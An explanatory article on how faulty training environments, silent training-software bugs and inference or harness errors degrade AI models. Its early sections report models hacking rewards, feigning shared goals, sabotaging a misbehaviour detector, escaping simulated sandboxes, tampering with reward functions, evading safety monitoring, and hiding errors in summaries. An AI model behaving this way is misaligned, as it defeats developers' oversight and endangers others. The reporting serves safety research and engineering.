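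Habits learned in a faulty environment can also spread to environments without the fault. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic discarded three days of training in which Mythos Preview had started to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic thinks the habit came from environments that did mention one. The model had also learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic changed the environments so that the model wouldn't learn this behaviour again.

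Those habits were mostly a nuisance, but cheating led to more serious misbehaviour in a study Anthropic published in November 2025, which The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* summarises. The researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. It learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to share its developers' aims, although nobody had trained it to deceive. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the study, it deliberately produced a weak tool for detecting misbehaviour.

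Further training on human ratings of its answers made the model behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned when programming. Telling it during training that reward hacking was allowed worked better and greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, while strict warnings against hacking increased it. The researchers think a model that cheats against instructions learns to break rules in general, while one that has permission learns only that this kind of task has a shortcut.

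This offers a partial alternative to fixing every environment, which may be impossible. But permission mainly limits the spread of cheating, and the model can still learn the shortcut instead of the task. Because the researchers supplied hints, the study doesn't measure how often a model would discover such hacks by itself.

### Training a model on 80 faulty environments

In an experiment reported in August 2026, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model (Opus is its line of large models) on 80 real environments that had faults. In some of them, monitoring had detected models hacking the reward during at least one actual training run. In the others, a quality review had found that a model could do so.

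The researchers then placed the model in simulated scenarios, some based on the Hugging Face attack and on incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions during security tests. Another language model simulated the computer systems, so the tested model's actions had no real effects. The tested model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox, the closed-off area where it was supposed to work, and attack systems belonging to its developer and to outsiders. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, give advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly try to get around safety monitoring to cheat.

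Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several of its public models. None misbehaved as much as the model did after the training. In September the company added a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, in which models were given a task they couldn't complete honestly and told that exploiting an unrelated weakness wouldn't count. The model trained on faulty environments, a variant of Claude Opus 4.8, attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did.

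The comparison with the earlier copy of the same model is probably the most useful, because the two differ only in the extra training. But Anthropic's summary doesn't mention a copy that received the same amount of training on 80 fault-free environments. Without one, it is hard to separate the effect of the faults from that of more practice at pursuing a score.

The numbers are also fairly rough. The 38% figure has an error range of 26% to 52%, about what 50 runs would produce. If each production model also had 50 runs, its true rate could be as high as 6% even with a result of zero.

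A bigger difficulty is that every environment in the experiment was faulty, whereas a normal training run mixes faulty environments with many more sound ones. The effect might shrink in proportion, the sound environments might cancel it out, or a few faulty ones might be enough for the model to learn most of the habit. The scenarios were also simulations, so a model that treated them as unreal was correct.

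Anthropic suspects that faulty environments contributed to its own security incidents but doesn't claim they were the only cause. Its September investigation found no single origin for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Vetting hasn't solved the problem in production models. In another simulated hacking exercise, an automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

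The experiment is therefore good evidence that faulty environments can cause serious misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence that they contribute disproportionately, because it tested no other causes for comparison.

### Vetting as a review process

Anthropic vets environments much as engineers review code. Software screens every environment before and during training, and a person decides what to do about anything it flags. The company has been building these tools since Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it didn't detect the model's tendency to hack rewards until late in training. The tools began as a few classifiers, which sort transcripts into categories, and grew into an automated review of all environments.

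By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to decide on every flag the vetting software raised, and problems arrived faster than staff could filter or fix them. For example, if software raises 60 flags a week and staff can settle 50, about 130 are waiting after three months. More sensitive software would find more faults but also lengthen the queue.

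This backlog and the leak of reasoning to graders led to the April freeze on changes to training environments, which lasted about a month. The company overhauled the underlying software so that every reward and environment had to conform to an agreed specification, and meanwhile asked environment owners to test and repair their environments. It also rebuilt the review process, and every repaired environment needed a new certification before it could return to training.

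During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfigurations. It reinstated the environments only after fixing them.

In some cases, human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't give the number of cases but says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

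When faults are fairly rare, many of the environments a screen flags can be sound. Bercovich and colleagues tested how well a language model could tell transcripts of hacking from honest ones. When set to wrongly flag 5% of honest transcripts, it caught 82% of the hacks if it could read the reasoning, and 44% if it saw only actions and their results. If a screen with the 82% detection rate and the same 5% error rate examined 1,000 environments, of which 100 were faulty, it would flag 82 faulty environments and 45 sound ones, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong. With the 44% detection rate, about half would be wrong.

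A reviewer who sees this many false alarms may start to expect them, especially if the environment's owner is keen to use it. If reviewers dismiss one in five of the 82 correct flags, about 16 faulty environments return to training. The software missed another 18, so about a third of the faulty environments remain in use. A flag is harder to dismiss if it comes with a working hack that the reviewer can replay.

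### What the 10% figure leaves out

The figure of more than 10% is evidence about the earlier vetting, because these environments were already in the production mix and automated review was supposed to cover all of them. Either the review had missed many of the faults, or it had found them and nobody had dealt with them yet.

It is much weaker evidence about the new vetting, because Anthropic hasn't said how many faults remained afterwards. The example above produced 127 flags and missed 18 faulty environments. A company with 300 faulty environments could also get 127 flags if its software found 115 of them and raised 12 false alarms, but it would have missed 185. The figure also gives equal weight to a broken task that taught the model nothing and a hack that the model practised thousands of times.

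A developer can estimate how many faults its reviewers miss by planting some in the environments they check. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds known weaknesses to command-line tasks so that software can reliably record whenever a model exploits one. The benchmark is meant to measure models, but the same method could test reviewers. If they caught 40 of 50 planted faults, they would probably miss about a fifth of real faults of similar difficulty.

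Another way to estimate how many faulty environments remain undetected is to have two teams search independently. Suppose the first finds 60, the second finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faulty environments, so it probably found about half of all of them. Its 50 would then be half of a total of about 100. The teams have found 80 between them, leaving about 20. This estimate is too low if both teams tend to overlook the same subtle faults.

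Developers can also test a grader before training starts. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, describes a test adopted after an agent began filling its answers with increasingly complex code. The code overwhelmed the language model that judged the answers, which then accepted wrong ones. Adding a style check stopped this. To test the grader, the developers altered reference solutions, making some changes that kept them valid and others that broke them, and checked whether the grader judged each version correctly.

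During training, thorough checks are often impractical to run on every attempt, so developers have to choose which attempts to check. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) compared several ways of choosing them in small models that already hacked in about a quarter of their attempts. On programming tasks, first checking the groups of attempts with the fewest passes brought hacking close to zero within about ten training steps. Checking groups in random order left hacking at 36% to 52%, even with about twice as many checks.

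This is probably because training scores each attempt against its group's average, so a hack is reinforced most strongly when most of its group fails. Scoring a detected hack the same as an ordinary failure worked no better than checking random groups, while scoring it below failure removed the hacking. This supports Knox's concern about treating cheating and admitted failure alike.

### Audits from outside

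Outside researchers can't usually inspect a company's private environments, but they can examine public ones. While reviewing tasks for a benchmark, Bercovich and colleagues noticed that an agent could fool more than 15% of the graders. They partly blame a growing market for environments, which pressures suppliers to deliver tasks quickly without searching thoroughly for hacks. The discovery led them to ask three leading models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks. In more than 40,000 attempts, they confirmed that 331 tasks (18%) were hackable.

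*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure at 409 tasks, or 22%. The difference is much larger for Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark with 89 tasks. The first paper includes 14 of them in its collection of hackable tasks, while the second counts 47. The papers share six authors and report the same total of 3,632 successful hacks, so they probably differ in how strictly they confirmed that a task was hackable. An isolated figure from a company is hard to interpret if the same group can arrive at 16% or 53% for one benchmark.

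These rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 10% either. The researchers told models to look for hacks, and a model in ordinary training might never find some of them. But a model in training also makes far more attempts, and training reinforces any hack that works.

Zeng and colleagues also tried to repair the tasks automatically. They first moved each grader to a separate sandbox, where the model couldn't alter it. One model then repeatedly searched for hacks while another patched the grader. Each patch had to pass a review that rejected weakened checks or changes to the task. Known good solutions still had to pass, and a model starting afresh had to be able to solve the task. The table gives results for 102 Terminal Bench tasks, with the stronger Claude Opus 5 as the attacker.

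| Attempts by Claude Opus 5 | Original task | Grader isolated | After repeated repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attempts that pass | 93% | 94% | 91% |
| Hacks that succeed without hints | 70% | 30% | 12% |
| Hacks that succeed with the grader's code visible | 99% | 96% | 63% |

Isolating the grader was alone enough to stop many hacks, and it needs no judgement about individual tasks. In the last row, however, a determined attacker who could read the grader's code still succeeded most of the time. Before the repairs, Opus 5 could hack 295 tasks without hints across all the benchmarks in the study. After the repairs, it failed all three attempts on 201 of them.

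The checks on each patch also mattered. In a simpler version of the method with one round of repair, removing the checks made hacking somewhat harder but also lowered the share of ordinary attempts that passed from 94% to 83%. Some patches had presumably made graders reject correct work. In training, this would replace one defect with another, because a task whose grader rejects honest solutions is effectively impossible.

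Comparable figures from other developers are hard to find. In summer 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, but mainly to contain and monitor its models better, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

OpenAI has also disclosed a case in which training seems to have rewarded deception. TRT Haber's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions to conceal errors in the summaries it uses to continue long tasks. OpenAI believes that misleading answers had earned higher rewards. The behaviour appeared in 2.15% of the model's summaries, compared with 0.27% for the later GPT-6 Astra. The training run ended on 30 May 2026, but a monitoring system did not detect the problem until 9 July, too late for an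 easy rollback like Anthropic's.

Most independent figures describe finished models, not the environments they were trained in. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. More recently, the security company Gray Swan measured reward hacking in 25 scenarios and found rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and more than 10% for models from several other companies, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. A low rate is good for users, but it could come from sound environments or from later training that suppressed a habit learned in faulty ones.

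Finding out which would require access to the environments. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal systems in October 2026, similar to the access its own risk assessors have. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions. If their access includes the training environments, they could randomly sample environments that had passed certification and count the remaining faults.

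## Silent errors in training software

Even with sound training environments and accurate graders, a developer can end up with a worse model if the software that turns text and scores into new weights has a bug. Such bugs are often silent, and the loss may look normal throughout training.

### A collection of 88 errors

Jiang and colleagues collected their 88 silent errors from public sources for the 2025 study that introduced TrainCheck, a tool for detecting such errors. Seventy came from issue reports on the code-sharing site GitHub, 16 from discussion forums and 2 from reports by organisations that had trained large models. The researchers searched closed GitHub issues for the words "correctness" and "silent". They kept well-documented cases that had a known cause and a serious effect, and that they could probably reproduce.

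| Where the cause lay | Share | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| User code | 32% | A missing or misplaced instruction |
| Framework | 32% | Wrong logic in a shared training library |
| Mathematical operations | 12% | Inaccurate matrix multiplication |
| Hardware | 12% | A faulty device or driver that corrupts memory |
| Compiler | 8% | Incorrect translation of the training code |
| Other | 4% | |

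Many of the user errors are easy to make. PyTorch adds each new gradient to the earlier ones until the program clears them, and one programmer forgot the line that clears them. Every update then included old gradients, which made training noisy but didn't stop it. Another program enlarged its training images to 1,024 pixels a side instead of 224, so the model had 21 times as many pixels to process. Loss and accuracy still changed from step to step. The main symptom was slowness, which is hard to recognise without knowing how long a step should take.

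The percentages cover only errors that somebody noticed and explained. Four fifths of the cases came from the GitHub issue trackers of popular libraries, where a mistake in a company's private training code would rarely appear. The share for user code may therefore be too low for companies that write much of their own software. Compilers account for only about seven of the 88 cases, yet a later study found 116 silent errors in a single compiler. The collection is better evidence that causes are spread across the whole system than of how common each one is.

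The usual training graphs seem to reveal few silent errors. Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 such errors, 6 of them from the collection, and looked for spikes, trends and anomalies in the training statistics. Together with an existing tool that checks the dimensions of the data, these methods caught 3. *TTrace* (2025), a paper on training spread across many processors, also calls graphs of the loss and of the gradient's size inefficient and ineffective for finding such bugs. Both papers promote an alternative tool, which is a reason to stress the graphs' weaknesses, but BLOOM's engineers had the same experience.

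### BLOOM's drifting copies

The research project BigScience built BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, in the open. According to BigScience (2022), training began on 11 March 2022 on 384 processors, and one copy of the model took up 48 of them.

Within each copy of the model, several processors each held a slice of every large layer. LayerNorms, small layers that rescale the numbers passing through the model, contain less than 1% of the weights. Splitting them would have saved little memory and added communication time, so each processor kept a full set of LayerNorm weights. These sets started out identical and should have received identical updates, so they should have stayed identical throughout training.

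The fault was in gradient clipping, which keeps one unusual batch of text from changing the weights too much. If the length of the whole gradient, ‖g‖, exceeds a limit c, the software shrinks every part of it in proportion:

clipped gradient = g × c / ‖g‖

Suppose c is 1 and a batch produces a gradient of length 4, so every part should shrink to a quarter. Four processors hold copies of a weight that equals 1.000. Its gradient is 0.8 and the learning rate is 0.01. With clipping, the weight should fall by 0.01 × 0.2, to 0.998. The bug meant that only the first processor clipped its gradient, so the other three copies fell by 0.01 × 0.8, to 0.992. When a later gradient is below the limit, all four copies move by about the same amount and the gap remains. The next clipped batch adds another error. (BLOOM's real update rule was more complicated, but the copies separated for the same reason.)

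Jiang and colleagues trace the bug to a misplaced instruction. When the software calculates ‖g‖, it should skip duplicates so that each copied weight is counted once, but when it clips the gradients, it has to include every copy. The instruction to skip duplicates was in the clipping code. A reviewer could easily have approved it, because the program did need such an instruction elsewhere.

Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* explains that a developer wrote this part of DeepSpeed, Microsoft's training library, at the last moment. The team had limited time on a French supercomputer and was under pressure to start. The log for the change, DeepSpeed's *bf16+pipeline parallelism*, lists several fixes to clipping and to the gradient length calculation. A later entry, "Also clip all tp rank parameters" ("tp ranks" are the processors that share a layer), appears to be the fix for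 BLOOM's error.

Nothing crashed, because each processor could calculate with its own copy. The drift would have become obvious only when somebody merged the slices into one file, for example to release the model or to continue training with a different arrangement of processors. Engineers found it by luck after ten days, while investigating another error. BLOOM completed 100 training steps about every three hours, so up to 8,000 steps had gone by.

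Jiang and colleagues give the repair time as 12 days in their paper's introduction, 9 in its case study and 4 in their conference slides. The project's records fit the four-day figure. On 24 March an engineer, thomasw21 (2022), in *Sync layer norm*, proposed a workaround that averaged the copies whenever the model used them. The next day, after colleagues had commented, thomasw21 planned to restart the training. That was 14 days after training began, which fits ten days before the repair started plus four days of repair. But the workaround was temporary, so the longer figures may include the permanent repair.

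A one-off correction would have been difficult because BLOOM kept two versions of each weight. It calculated with a 16-bit version, while the optimizer (the component that applies updates) adjusted a more precise 32-bit version and then copied it over the 16-bit one. If the engineers had corrected only the 16-bit weights, the next update would have overwritten the correction. They therefore averaged the copies at every step until they could repair the 32-bit weights.

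The first version of this workaround also contained a silent error. The operation that added up the copies also replaced each copy with the total, so four nearly equal copies would have become about four times too large every time the model ran. When a colleague tried stopping the training and resuming it from a checkpoint, the program crashed at a line that required the gradient's length to be positive. The crash seems to have led thomasw21 to the mistake. The original bug caused no such crash and lasted ten days, whereas this one lasted about a day.

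Jiang and colleagues measured the damage from drifting copies by reproducing the original bug in a small language model trained on program code. Four processors shared each layer. The table shows how much the loss rose when the researchers merged the drifted copies, measured on two sets of text held back from training.

| Training steps | Rise in validation loss | Rise in test loss |
|---|---|---|
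| 2,000 | 0.014 (1.14%) | 0.032 (2.74%) |
| 4,000 | 0.033 (3.05%) | 0.047 (4.67%) |

The loss rises when the separate copies are merged, probably because the other layers have adapted to those copies and the merged version matches none of them exactly. This would also explain why the loss looked normal during training.

The experiment doesn't show how much the clipping error harmed BLOOM itself, and nobody trained a second BLOOM without the error to check. BLOOM was far larger, and it had about three more months of training after the repair to recover. Hugging Face calls the training "surprisingly smooth" and doesn't mention the error, so the team may have thought it did little lasting harm.

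### An average of averages

BLOOM's loss accurately measured the model as it ran. In October 2024, however, developers found an error in the loss calculation itself in widely used training libraries, including Hugging Face's Transformers.

Training is usually steadier when each update uses a large batch of text, but a large batch may not fit in a processor's memory. Gradient accumulation avoids this problem by processing several small batches, combining their gradients and then updating the weights once. The result should be the same as for one large batch.

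The faulty code averaged the loss within each small batch and then took the average of those averages. This is correct only if every batch contains the same number of tokens. Suppose one batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0 and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0:

correct average = (10 × 2.0 + 90 × 1.0) / 100 = 1.1

faulty average = (2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.5

The update is also wrong, because the short batch contains 10% of the tokens but gets 50% of the weight. Each of its tokens therefore counts nine times as much as a token in the long batch.

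More generally, let n be the number of tokens in a batch and L its mean loss. Then

faulty average − correct average = −Cov(n, L) / (mean of n)

The covariance, Cov(n, L), is positive when longer batches tend to have higher losses and negative when they tend to have lower ones. In the example it is −20 and the mean batch has 50 tokens, which gives the difference of 0.4. If length and loss are unrelated, the covariance is close to zero and the reported loss is about right, even though the software still weights the tokens incorrectly. If they are related, the loss curve shifts modestly up or down and looks like a normal curve for slightly harder or easier data.

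The error should have done little harm in early training on general text, because developers normally cut that text into pieces of equal length. It mattered more in fine-tuning, where a model learns from example conversations and one answer may be a hundred times longer than another.

The formula was wrong because accumulation should reproduce the result of a large batch. Someone who switched to smaller batches to save memory also changed what the model was learning, probably without knowing it. Two teams with the same data and settings but different processors could get different models. The faulty formula comes close to giving every answer equal weight, whatever its length, which some developers do deliberately.

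A separate accumulation bug in DeepSpeed left the last small batch before each update out of the averaging across processors. The processors then started the update with different gradients, much as they had in BLOOM.

A wrong measurement can make a good model look bad. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* examined 1,168 closed bug reports for Keras, a programming interface to Google's TensorFlow, and found 77 silent bugs that users could reproduce. In one, a small model classified everything correctly, but its reported accuracy dropped to 50% after its user saved and reloaded it. The study attributes the drop to a change in the weights. However, the reloaded model's loss was still zero on the same four examples, which would be impossible if it had got half of them wrong. The fault was more likely in the calculation of accuracy.

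### Errors beneath the training code

Correct training code can also give wrong results if the software beneath it alters the calculation. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, rewrites a model's code to make it run faster. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 cases in which the rewritten code silently gave different answers from the original.

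They started with 2,542 closed issues from April 2023 to April 2025 and removed those about other things, such as crashes and feature requests, and those that PyTorch's developers hadn't confirmed. Of the 126 separate errors that remained, they dropped 10 (about 8%) because nobody had clearly explained the cause. This study therefore favours errors that people understand, as Jiang and colleagues' does, but it reports how many confirmed errors were left out for this reason.

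PyTorch's developers take these errors seriously. In the final year of that period, they gave 296 reports high priority, of which 57 were about wrong answers from the compiler and 58 were about compiler crashes.

About a fifth of the 116 errors involved changes made "in place", overwriting existing numbers instead of creating new ones. For example, a program might store a list of numbers, give part of the list a second name, and then add 1 to every number in the original list. The second name refers to the same memory, so it should now give the new values. If the compiler doesn't keep track of this shared memory, the program may return the old values.

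In other cases the compiler reuses code it prepared for different conditions. One error in Jiang and colleagues' collection appeared when a program ran the model for one step without calculating gradients. The compiler reused the code from that step for later steps that needed different code, and the model stopped learning. It was hard to work out when this had happened unless the developer had recorded the loss at every step.

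One compiler error kept OLMo, an earlier model from the family that includes Olmo 3, from converging, which means that its loss failed to settle at a low level. Anyone could see this on a graph of the loss, but nothing on the graph indicated that the compiler was at fault. A developer would probably check the data or the learning rate first.

Specialised testing tools miss most of these errors. Li and colleagues ran five such tools on a set of known compiler errors, and the tools together found 33.8%. The researchers then used a language model to alter existing tests to resemble the conditions behind past errors. This uncovered 23 new errors. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them and gave 14 high priority.

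The compiler in turn depends on kernels, small programs that carry out individual calculations on a processor. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a faulty kernel at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, which was training a model for text and images on about a thousand processors. The kernel contained a race condition, an error that depends on which of several simultaneous operations finishes first. Certain rare patterns of tokens triggered the error, which corrupted a few rows in the table that converts tokens to numbers.

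At step 3,080 the loss exactly matched that of a correct run. At step 3,081 it differed by about 0.00001, on a loss between 4 and 5. The next step used the corrupted numbers, which spread the error to other processors. By the time the two loss curves visibly separated, most of the processors held wrong values.

In this case a graph did help, because an alert on the size of the gradient went off after more than 3,000 steps. But the alert didn't show where the fault was, and expert engineers spent five days switching features on and off without finding it. They eventually needed to compare the run's numbers with those from a correct run, down to the last bit.

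Zhou and colleagues also found 21 machines at ByteDance that silently corrupted data, although all had passed the manufacturers' health checks. One such fault appeared in a run on 1,024 machines but not in a repeat on 512, because the repeat left out the faulty machine. Code review would not have caught these faults, because the code was correct.

### Lower quality and less safe behaviour

The evidence on all these errors is about general quality, such as the loss, the accuracy or whether training converged. None of it shows that a model became more willing to cause harm. The best evidence of such a change comes from an accident with the data.

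Anthropic reported the accident in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Early versions of the model often followed harmful instructions in system prompts, even in extreme cases. In one test, the prompt told the model to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, and the model placed orders for fentanyl and stolen identities and tried extensively to obtain weapons-grade nuclear material. While investigating this behaviour, the company found that it had "mistakenly omitted the only finetuning dataset that included harmful system prompts", according to a passage quoted in *Notes on Claude 4 system card*.

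Fortune (2025) reports that early versions would also help to plan terrorist attacks when asked, and that Anthropic said restoring the dataset largely solved the problem. This is fairly good evidence that the omission was an important cause, though the company may have changed other things between versions. The model had already been through fairly substantial safety training, which evidently hadn't taught it to resist this kind of prompt.

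The training code may have worked correctly on the data it received, so this was probably closer to a misconfiguration than a programming error. It was still silent, because the training loss covers only the text that is present and couldn't show that something was missing. The company could have found out simply by comparing the list of datasets it had planned to use with the list the software loaded.

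Even measuring the loss on a broad sample of text that included harmful system prompts would hardly have helped, because rare cases barely affect an average. If such prompts made up one in 10,000 tokens and the loss on them rose by 2, the average would rise by only 0.0002, about a seventieth of the smallest rise in the BLOOM reproduction. A serious change in safety can therefore affect the loss much less than a small decline in general quality does. A model with a visibly higher loss may also refuse dangerous requests just as often as before.

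Errors in general training software could affect safety indirectly. In fine-tuning data, refusals are often much shorter than helpful answers. If a refusal has 10 tokens, a helpful answer has 90, and each forms its own small batch, the accumulation error would raise the refusal's influence from 10% to 50%, which might teach the model to refuse too much. If the short answers were careless agreements to dangerous requests, the same error might make the model less safe. Finding out would require training two copies of a model on the same data, one with the error and one without, and giving both the same safety tests.

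## Errors in the software that delivers a model to users

A correctly trained model can still give users bad answers if there are errors in the programs that deliver it. These programs assign each request to a server, run the model, pick the tokens and control how much of the conversation the model receives. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers 929 bugs from the public records of five programs for running language models.

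Such errors are usually quick to undo, but finding them can take weeks, as it did at Anthropic in 2025 and again in 2026.

### Three faults in one month

In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Such complaints are common, and Anthropic began investigating only late in the month, when the complaints had become more frequent. It found three separate faults with overlapping effects.

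| Fault | Began | What users saw | Fixed or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers | 4 to 18 September |
| Corrupted token probabilities | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, syntax errors in code | 2 September |
| Compiler fault in choosing tokens | 25 or 26 August | Odd word choices, because the likeliest token was sometimes missing | 4 to 12 September |

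The routing fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a version of Claude Sonnet 4 with a context of a million tokens, and these requests got worse answers. At first the fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests.

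The harm was uneven because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the message before. One user could have a whole conversation with a misconfigured server while another saw nothing wrong. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted, but fewer than four in a million requests made through Google's cloud service were. Users therefore disagreed about whether there was a problem.

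A misconfiguration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, corrupted the model's token probabilities. An optimisation meant to save time occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear, so an answer in English might contain a Thai greeting.

### The workaround that hid a compiler fault

The third fault was in token sampling, the step that turns the model's calculations into text. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score z, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

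P(token i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the likeliest tokens, and at zero the software simply takes the top one.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris" with probability 0.95, "a" with 0.02, "located" with 0.015 and "the" with 0.01. Thousands of unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.005. If the software sampled from the full list, it would pick an unsuitable token about once in 200 tokens, or several times in a long answer. Top-p sampling avoids this by keeping only the most likely tokens, added in order until their combined probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.99, the software keeps the four tokens above and ignores the rest.

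To find the most likely tokens, the software has to sort a very long list spread across many chips. Anthropic saved time by using approximate top-k, a quick method for finding the highest entries. The method can make mistakes near the bottom of its selection, where they hardly matter, but a fault in the compiler for Google's chips sometimes made it drop the most likely token.

If "Paris" is missing in the example, the software rescales the other three probabilities, and "a" gets 44%. The model might then write "a city on the Seine called Paris", and a grader would mark the answer correct.

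This fault had been present for some time, but a workaround for a different problem had hidden it. Engineers added the workaround in December 2024, after noticing that the software occasionally dropped the most likely token at temperature zero. They later traced that problem to rounding. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed, so two operations could give different results for which token was most likely. In a simplified example, 0.4012 becomes about 0.4004 in the 16-bit format. If one operation records the highest probability as 0.4012 and another searches the 16-bit list for a value at least that high, the search finds nothing and the most likely token is dropped.

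In August 2025 the engineers rewrote the sampling code to fix the rounding, and removed the workaround because they believed it was no longer needed. Removing it exposed the fault in approximate top-k.

A reviewer would have had little reason to object. The engineers had correctly explained the rounding problem and written a short program that reproduced it. The remaining fault was in the compiler, outside the code under review. It appeared only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), and whether it appeared could also depend on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, so a unit test run on one would also have passed.

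It might have been safer to leave the workaround in place for a few weeks and count how often it still changed the chosen token. If the new code had solved the problem, the count would have been zero.

Anthropic withdrew the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September, after its users reported matching symptoms. Anthropic could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the change there too. It has since switched to an exact top-k, which turned out to cause much less slowdown than it once had.

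### Reasoning deleted on every turn

The Claude Code fault of March 2026 was in the harness, and the servers were working properly. When Claude works on a program, it alternates between reasoning and actions such as editing a file. The harness normally sends all earlier reasoning back with each request, so the model can see why it made its previous edits.

Processing a long history from the beginning each time would take a lot of computation, so Anthropic's servers keep the results temporarily in a prompt cache. If the user leaves for an hour, the cache expires, and the servers must process the whole history again for the next message. According to InfoQ, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave the extreme example of a 900,000-token session, where this one message could use up a significant part of the user's allowance.

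On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to reduce this cost. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the harness was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, which would shorten the expensive first request, and then go back to sending the full history. Instead, for the rest of the session, it sent every request with an instruction for the servers to keep only the latest block of reasoning.

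Suppose the model wrote five blocks of reasoning before the break and writes another after each request. The first request after the break correctly contains only block 5. The second should contain at least blocks 5 and 6 but has only block 6, and the tenth has only block 14. An automated test would have passed if it checked only that the harness cleared old reasoning on the first request after an idle hour.

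Anthropic explains that Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its approach. Users noticed that it was forgetful, repeated itself and used tools strangely. If a user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the harness treated the message as a new turn and discarded even the reasoning behind the current step. The change that caused this was meant to save money, but requests with missing reasoning no longer matched the cache and cost more to process, which probably made many sessions more expensive. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

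Human and automated reviewers, unit tests, tests of the whole product and trial use by staff had all missed the bug. It arose from the interaction between the harness, the servers' interface and the model's extended reasoning, so a reviewer who understood only one of these could easily have approved the code. Ordinary tests also rarely leave a session idle for an hour and then continue it for several turns.

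Staff often used versions of Claude Code that differed from the public one. Two unrelated experiments made the fault harder to reproduce. One of them, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions. Engineers released a fix on 10 April.

Anthropic later reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty pull requests. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related code repositories for context, while Opus 4.6 did not find it. This is encouraging, but it is a single bug that Anthropic already knew about. The company doesn't say how many attempts each model made, how many false alarms they raised, or whether Opus 4.7 would have succeeded without the extra repositories. It seems to consider the context important, since it is now giving the reviewer access to more repositories.

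Anthropic introduced another problem within a week of the fix. When it released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, it added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100, because the model tends to write at length. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the wider investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

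A drop on one evaluation among many can be a coincidence. With 20 evaluations and a 5% false-alarm rate, on average one will show a difference even if nothing has changed. Coincidence is less likely here because the result was similar for both models.

### Faults at other developers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts of its software errors, which could make its software look worse than that of companies that publish less. Similar errors have occurred elsewhere.

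On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT started answering in nonsense. OpenAI (2024) explained that an optimisation had introduced a bug in the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. The programs doing this calculation gave wrong results on some graphics chip configurations, so the model chose slightly wrong numbers. According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Went Berserk, Giving Nonsensical Responses All Night*, OpenAI acknowledged the problem at 6:40 in the evening, New York time, and reported it resolved at 11:14 the next morning. Anthropic's problem with corrupted probabilities, which left most answers readable, lasted about eight days. Obvious nonsense is probably much easier to catch than an occasional strange word.

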